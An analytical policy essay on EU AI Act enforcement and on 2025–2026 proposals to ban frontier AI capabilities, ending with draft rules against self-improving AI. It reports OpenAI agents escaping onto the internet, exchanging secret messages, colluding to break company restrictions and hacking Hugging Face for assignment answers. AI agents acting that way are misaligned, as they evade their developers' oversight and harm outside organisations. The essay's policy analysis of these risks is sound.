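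On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI.

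So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In November, the Commission requested more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of the Commission restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The United States seems to have gone further. Bertuzzi mentions that a model based on Anthropic's Mythos was pulled under American export controls over concerns about its cyber capabilities.

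It isn't clear that the Act covers the incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to testing because it exempts research. The Code's drafters disagreed about the safety duties, which they applied to a model's whole life, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can't use its strongest power until a model goes on sale, and a model that escapes human control might do damage in the laboratory before then.

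### A conditional ban or a line drawn by the company

These rules arguably amount to a ban that applies case by case. Signatories promise not to release models with unacceptable risks, and the Commission can have a model taken off the market. Unlike a fixed list of prohibitions, this approach doesn't require a new law each time a model acquires an unexpected ability. It also keeps useful models on sale if their safeguards work. A prohibition written in 2023 might have named abilities that turned out to be harmless and missed the ones behind the incidents of 2026.

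The alternative reading is that the company decides what is forbidden. It chooses the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules using definitions it has little power over. Companies rely on judgement as well as technical findings to decide what counts as safe or when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these judgements as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

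Others want the EU to verify more of what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organisations, two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results and, if necessary, escalate from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

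The AI Office has few people to do this verification. Agence Europe reported before the new powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office also has to deal with risks other than catastrophic ones. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights.

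The second reading better describes current practice. Before a release, the company applies its own limit, and no published case shows the Commission overruling that limit. The ban on intimate images also depends on safeguards, but it works differently. Legislators named the result they would not accept, so a company cannot defend a poor filter by saying it met the company's own target. For the most capable models, legislators named the kinds of harm but left developers to propose how much risk is too much. The Commission could change this without a new law by rejecting a developer's justification and requesting the model's withdrawal. Other developers would then know one level of risk that the Commission will not accept, even if their own frameworks allow it.

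## Proposals to ban dangerous frontier capabilities

In 2025 and 2026, campaigners and politicians called for limits on what the most advanced AI models can do, whatever people use them for. None of the four main proposals would amend the AI Act. One is a bill in the US Congress, two are public appeals, and the British government hopes to turn the fourth into an international agreement.

### The four proposals

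The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was published on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 signatories, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. It asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, building on existing international rules and AI companies' existing promises. It leaves the choice of red lines to governments. The organisers' examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons, releasing AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. With less than a month left before that deadline, governments do not appear close to an agreement.

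Chinese and Western researchers had drawn up a more definite list at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving their developers.

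The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted this demand in a draft bill on data centres. The proposed prohibition resembles a moratorium but has no end date.

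Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It has not become law. The bill has three layers, the first two of which come from Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*:

1. A permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
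2. An immediate pause on work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and companies would then need a charter from it.
3. A ban on any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits.

The third layer is the broadest. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has one. The list of precursors begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and includes the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also includes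 the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The list is similar to the one from Beijing, but the bill adds prison sentences of up to 20 years.

The British plan is the least prohibitive of the four. On 30 November 2026, prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Of these, only human oversight could easily become a ban, and governments would first have to agree on what counts as control. Some British legislators want to go further, and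 *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill that, like the American one, would ban superintelligent AI.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of a ban argue mainly that companies are already losing control of their products. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors cite the escape of OpenAI's agents, which came to light in July 2026. More than 1,000 agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

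Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said in some form that they would stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, but the sponsors say that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments, with each company deciding how much risk to accept, "is not how this works in any other industry". The same criticism applies to the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers propose their own limits.

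Probably the best evidence for a ban comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November in which the institute's director and research director told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Because these officials can't vouch for any safeguard, the cost-benefit view of bans gives a reason to prohibit the technology. But their letter supports a ban that lasts until such safeguards exist, as proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence, more than it supports the permanent ban in the American bill.

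Opponents mostly point to the benefits that a ban would forgo. Daniel Castro, president of the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower prices (ITIF 2026). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too looks forward to medical breakthroughs. This answers Castro only in part, because if the most useful research systems are also those that "greatly accelerate" AI research, the ban would take away some of the benefits that Casar wants to keep.

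President Donald Trump objects for a different reason. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, adding that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Supporters of the British ban also appeal to national security. One of them, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, warned that a superintelligence developed in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The two sides disagree about whether a country could control a superintelligence it built. If it could, giving up the race would be dangerous, but a country would gain nothing by building a system it couldn't control.

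Not everyone who fears superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an American campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

### Inherent wrongs and matters of degree

A ban on superintelligence could arguably rest on the claim that building it is inherently wrong, which is how the Commission justifies the bans in Article 5. Few other proposals for capability bans rest on so clear a principle. Sanders argues that the future of humanity should not be in the hands of a few technology companies. On this view, a company that builds something nobody can control wrongs everyone it endangers, even if no harm results, because it never asked for their consent.

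The Statement on Superintelligence weakens the claim, however, because its signatories would lift the ban if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported building it. The Commission considered a similarly conditional moratorium on facial recognition in 2020.

Most of the precursor traits are matters of degree. A search engine gives a little help to a chemist who wants to make a nerve agent, and a model that bluffs a human at poker is deceiving them. To ban these traits, legislators need to specify how much help or deception is too much. Without a threshold like the "significant harm" in the AI Act's ban on manipulation, a ban on deception would cover many harmless systems.

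### Defining and observing a capability

Live facial recognition is fairly easy to identify because it involves a camera, a watchlist and a police force. "Superintelligence" is much harder to define, as changes to the American proposal show. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposed to cover systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Three weeks later, the bill itself covered only systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks.

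Suppose the new department tests a model on 100 tasks. The model matches human performance on 25, beats it on 45 and does worse on 30. The first definition probably covers this model, because it matches or beats humans on 70 tasks, which is a broad range. The second does not, because the model beats humans on only 45 tasks, which is less than half. The result would change if the department compared the model with leading experts instead of average adults, or added ten tasks that require a body.

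Other definitions rely on outcomes a system might cause, such as human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that such definitions are legally useless, because a regulator has to act before the outcome occurs. It recommends precise thresholds for dangerous precursors, modeled on nuclear treaties. The American bill bans precursors, but it defines them as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, so regulators would still have to predict outcomes.

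The amount of computation used in training is the most precise threshold available, and authorities can check it against a data centre's records. But it becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to reach today and the amount needed falls by a factor of three every year, then after t years it takes

10^26 / 3^t operations,

which drops below 10^25 when t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1. A pause that applied only above 10^25 would miss the ability after about two years. Lowering the threshold every year would solve this, but it would also bring in more and more harmless models.

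A general model can also develop a dangerous capability that nobody planned, whereas organizations install citizen-scoring systems deliberately. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report on the model, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns help with known weapons, and the higher one concerns new kinds of weapon. A flat ban on models that reach the lower threshold would therefore apply to a product that companies use every day for programming and office work.

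Such a ban would also change how developers test. A company that can keep selling its model with extra safeguards can be cautious and assume that the model has reached a threshold. If the same finding made it a crime to possess the model, the company would have a strong incentive to run easier tests or interpret doubtful results in its own favour. Outside evaluators would help only if the law gave them access without the company's consent.

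### Powerful defenders and lost benefits

Frontier capabilities have much more powerful defenders than most of the practices that Article 5 bans. The president of the United States wants his country to reach superintelligence first, and the leading developers are among the most valuable companies in the world.

The benefits at stake are also large and already visible. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares in the company. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. A developer that stopped using AI this way would expect to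 fall behind quickly.

But the politics could change. Casar thinks a "skinny bill" against self-improving AI alone might win some Republican votes. The ban on AI-generated intimate images passed within months of the Grok scandal, and the OpenAI incident has already led to a bill. Developers would probably fight a ban on automated AI research much harder, though, because they would have to give up the work they expect to matter most, while Grok's makers could add filters and keep their product.

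### Harm that has not happened yet

Reason criticises the American bill for banning systems based on what they could do rather than harm they have done. This objection is too broad, because it would also apply to the AI Act's bans, which do not require harm to have occurred, and to laws in most countries against keeping explosives at home.

The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so estimates of the danger vary enormously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) opens by citing a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. It then asks what governments should do if the chance were "only" 10%, and proposes a treaty to postpone the technology, potentially for decades. Hardly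 any benefit could justify a risk of roughly 10%, but if the risk is one in a million, the treaty would delay new medicines for very little added safety. Governments could count past cases of fake nude images, but they have no past cases of superintelligence to show which estimate is right.

The European Commission's 2026 review is a poor model for deciding whether to ban dangerous frontier capabilities, because it excluded hypothetical incidents. The Commission also judged some suggestions for new bans in light of "the current stage of AI development and deployment". Under that method, a capability could qualify for a ban only after it existed, when a developer would already have customers for it.

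The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can escape a company's controls and break into other organisations, a risk that was hypothetical when the Commission's data ended in May 2025. Because they don't show that a more capable system would try to disempower humanity, they support rules on containment and monitoring more strongly than they support a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Overlap with other law

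The Commission could turn down a capability ban for the same reason it turned down a ban on malware-making AI: the AI Act's duties on systemic risk already address much of what the ban would cover. In the United States, a ban would overlap with much less existing regulation. Casar says that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". A U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), offers an alternative to a ban and would set up a federal programme for evaluating advanced systems.

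The Act may not cover laboratory work before release, the stage that matters most to campaigners. Adding a capability to Article 5 would not change this, because the Act's exemptions for research and military systems also apply to its bans. A ban on developing superintelligence would need either a change to those exemptions or a separate law. The EU has little power to legislate on military systems.

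### Enforcement

The American bill threatens companies with dissolution and individuals with prison, while the AI Act relies on fines. Prison sentences may deter an executive who would treat a fine as a business expense. But Reason points out that prison sentences would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and anyone who trains a powerful model today knows it may turn out to be good at AI research. Prosecutors could therefore charge much of the industry, though they might not charge anyone.

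How easily authorities can detect violations depends on the stage at which a ban applies. They can find a large training run because it needs a data centre full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. They would find it much harder to learn how a company uses its models internally, and nobody can reliably recall a model once people have downloaded it. This favours bans that apply before or during training, but regulators know least at that stage about what the model will be able to do.

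A national ban would not stop developers abroad either. The sponsors of the American bill want to use treaties and export controls, but Trump told the UN in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The 2025 draft treaty would limit training computation and require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips. This is technically plausible because few companies make the most advanced chips. The treaty would also require the United States and China to let inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

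### Drafting a ban on self-improving AI

Many of these problems come up when one tries to write an actual rule. AI that improves AI without human direction is a good test, because it appears in the American bill and in the red lines from Beijing, and because Casar wants a separate law on it. The simplest version is a flat prohibition:

> Nobody may develop, supply or use an AI system that can improve AI models without human direction.

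The alternative follows the EU's safeguard-based rule for general image generators:

> Nobody may release an AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly improve AI models without human direction, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this.

The table applies both to five invented cases.

| Case | Flat prohibition | Ban on release without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A programming model that could run AI experiments alone but always stops to ask for approval | Banned | Permitted, if users cannot easily turn the approval step off |
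| A laboratory lets 1,000 agents design and train its next model for a month, but never releases the agents | Banned | Not covered |
| A program that adjusts a spam filter automatically | Banned | Banned, unless someone approves each adjustment |
| A downloadable model from which a stranger removes the approval step | Original and altered version banned | Original possibly permitted; releasing the altered version banned |
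| A model that passes every test until users connect it to new software and it starts running experiments alone | Banned from the start, though nobody knew | Permitted, if the developer corrects it promptly |

The flat prohibition covers the laboratory in the second row, the case that worries campaigners most. It also outlaws the programming model, even though that model always waits for a human, because the prohibition applies to an ability regardless of how anyone uses it. The developer in the last row unknowingly breaks the law.

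The ban on release treats the programming model and its developer more sensibly, but it does not cover systems that stay inside the laboratory. This gap would hardly matter for intimate images, because a generator that never leaves the company's computers does little damage. Self-improving AI, however, may become dangerous before the company releases anything.

Both drafts ban the spam filter program, which is absurd. Legislators could fix this by limiting the rule to general-purpose models, but they would still have to explain "human direction". If a manager tells the agents to build a better model and comes back a month later, the manager has directed them in some sense. A third draft could avoid some of these difficulties by describing an activity:

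> No developer may let AI systems start general-purpose model training runs that together exceed 10^24 operations in a month unless a named person has reviewed and approved each run.

This covers the laboratory but not the programming model or the spam filter. Inspectors could compare the approvals with the data centre's records. The limit applies to the monthly total because agents could otherwise split one large experiment into 100 small ones. The 10^24 figure is arbitrary, and better algorithms would gradually make it too high.

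The third draft also misses agents that might improve a model by rewriting the software around it, without any training. The named person might also approve everything, because someone who has to review 400 runs in an eight-hour day has only 72 seconds for each, too little for a proper review. The Act's high-risk rules have the same weakness wherever they depend on a person to check the AI system.

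The draft now bans a practice, letting AI run large experiments without review, rather than a capability. In that respect it resembles the older bans in Article 5. A developer could own a model that can do AI research as long as people decided what it did. Supporters of the American bill would say this is too weak, because a sufficiently capable system might act without approval. They would be right if such a system already existed, so the draft works only for models that their developers can still control.

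### Blinding lasers and human cloning

Governments have occasionally banned a technology before it was in wide use. In October 1995, a UN conference in Vienna adopted a protocol that forbids countries to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale, and the United States had been developing several laser systems that could damage eyes. The American government dropped its opposition to a ban shortly before the conference, and the Pentagon then cancelled one of its programmes.

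This case shows that governments can ban a weapon before it has harmed many people, and that a military power may give up a weapon it is developing. But the ban covers only laser weapons designed to blind people. Almost any powerful laser can blind someone, and armies kept the ones they use to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy sensors. Blinding someone as an incidental effect of a legitimate use does not violate the protocol. An AI rule modelled on it would forbid companies to build a system designed to help make biological weapons, but would not affect a general model that picked up the same ability from its training data.

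Human reproductive cloning at first seems a closer comparison. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within a year, the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids reproductive cloning. Nobody has produced credible evidence that a cloned child has been born, although several countries, including the United States at federal level, never passed a ban.

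Britain's 2001 law on human cloning is the most useful precedent for anyone drafting an AI ban. The law made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any method other than fertilisation. Legislators chose to ban a single physical step that a doctor cannot take by accident. They did not forbid knowledge of cloning or the creation of cloned embryos for research, which Britain allowed under licence. At the United Nations, by contrast, several governments wanted to ban research cloning as well, others refused, and the negotiations ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration.

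An AI law could also target one deliberate step, such as starting a training run above a certain size or giving a model control over its successor's training, but that step would separate harmful from useful work less clearly than implanting an embryo does. A large training run may produce a medical research tool, a system that helps terrorists, or a single model that can do both, and the developer may not know which until the run ends.

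Cloning a person also offered little benefit and had a terrible safety record. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and most scientists opposed trying the method on humans. Governments didn't fear losing a war or an export market to a rival that cloned people first, but AI developers and their governments do fear such losses if a rival gets ahead in AI. Several of the precursor traits in the American bill already belong to products on sale, so those traits are past the stage at which blinding lasers and cloning were easy to ban. Superintelligence may not be, but nobody can yet name the step in building it that corresponds to implanting the embryo in cloning.
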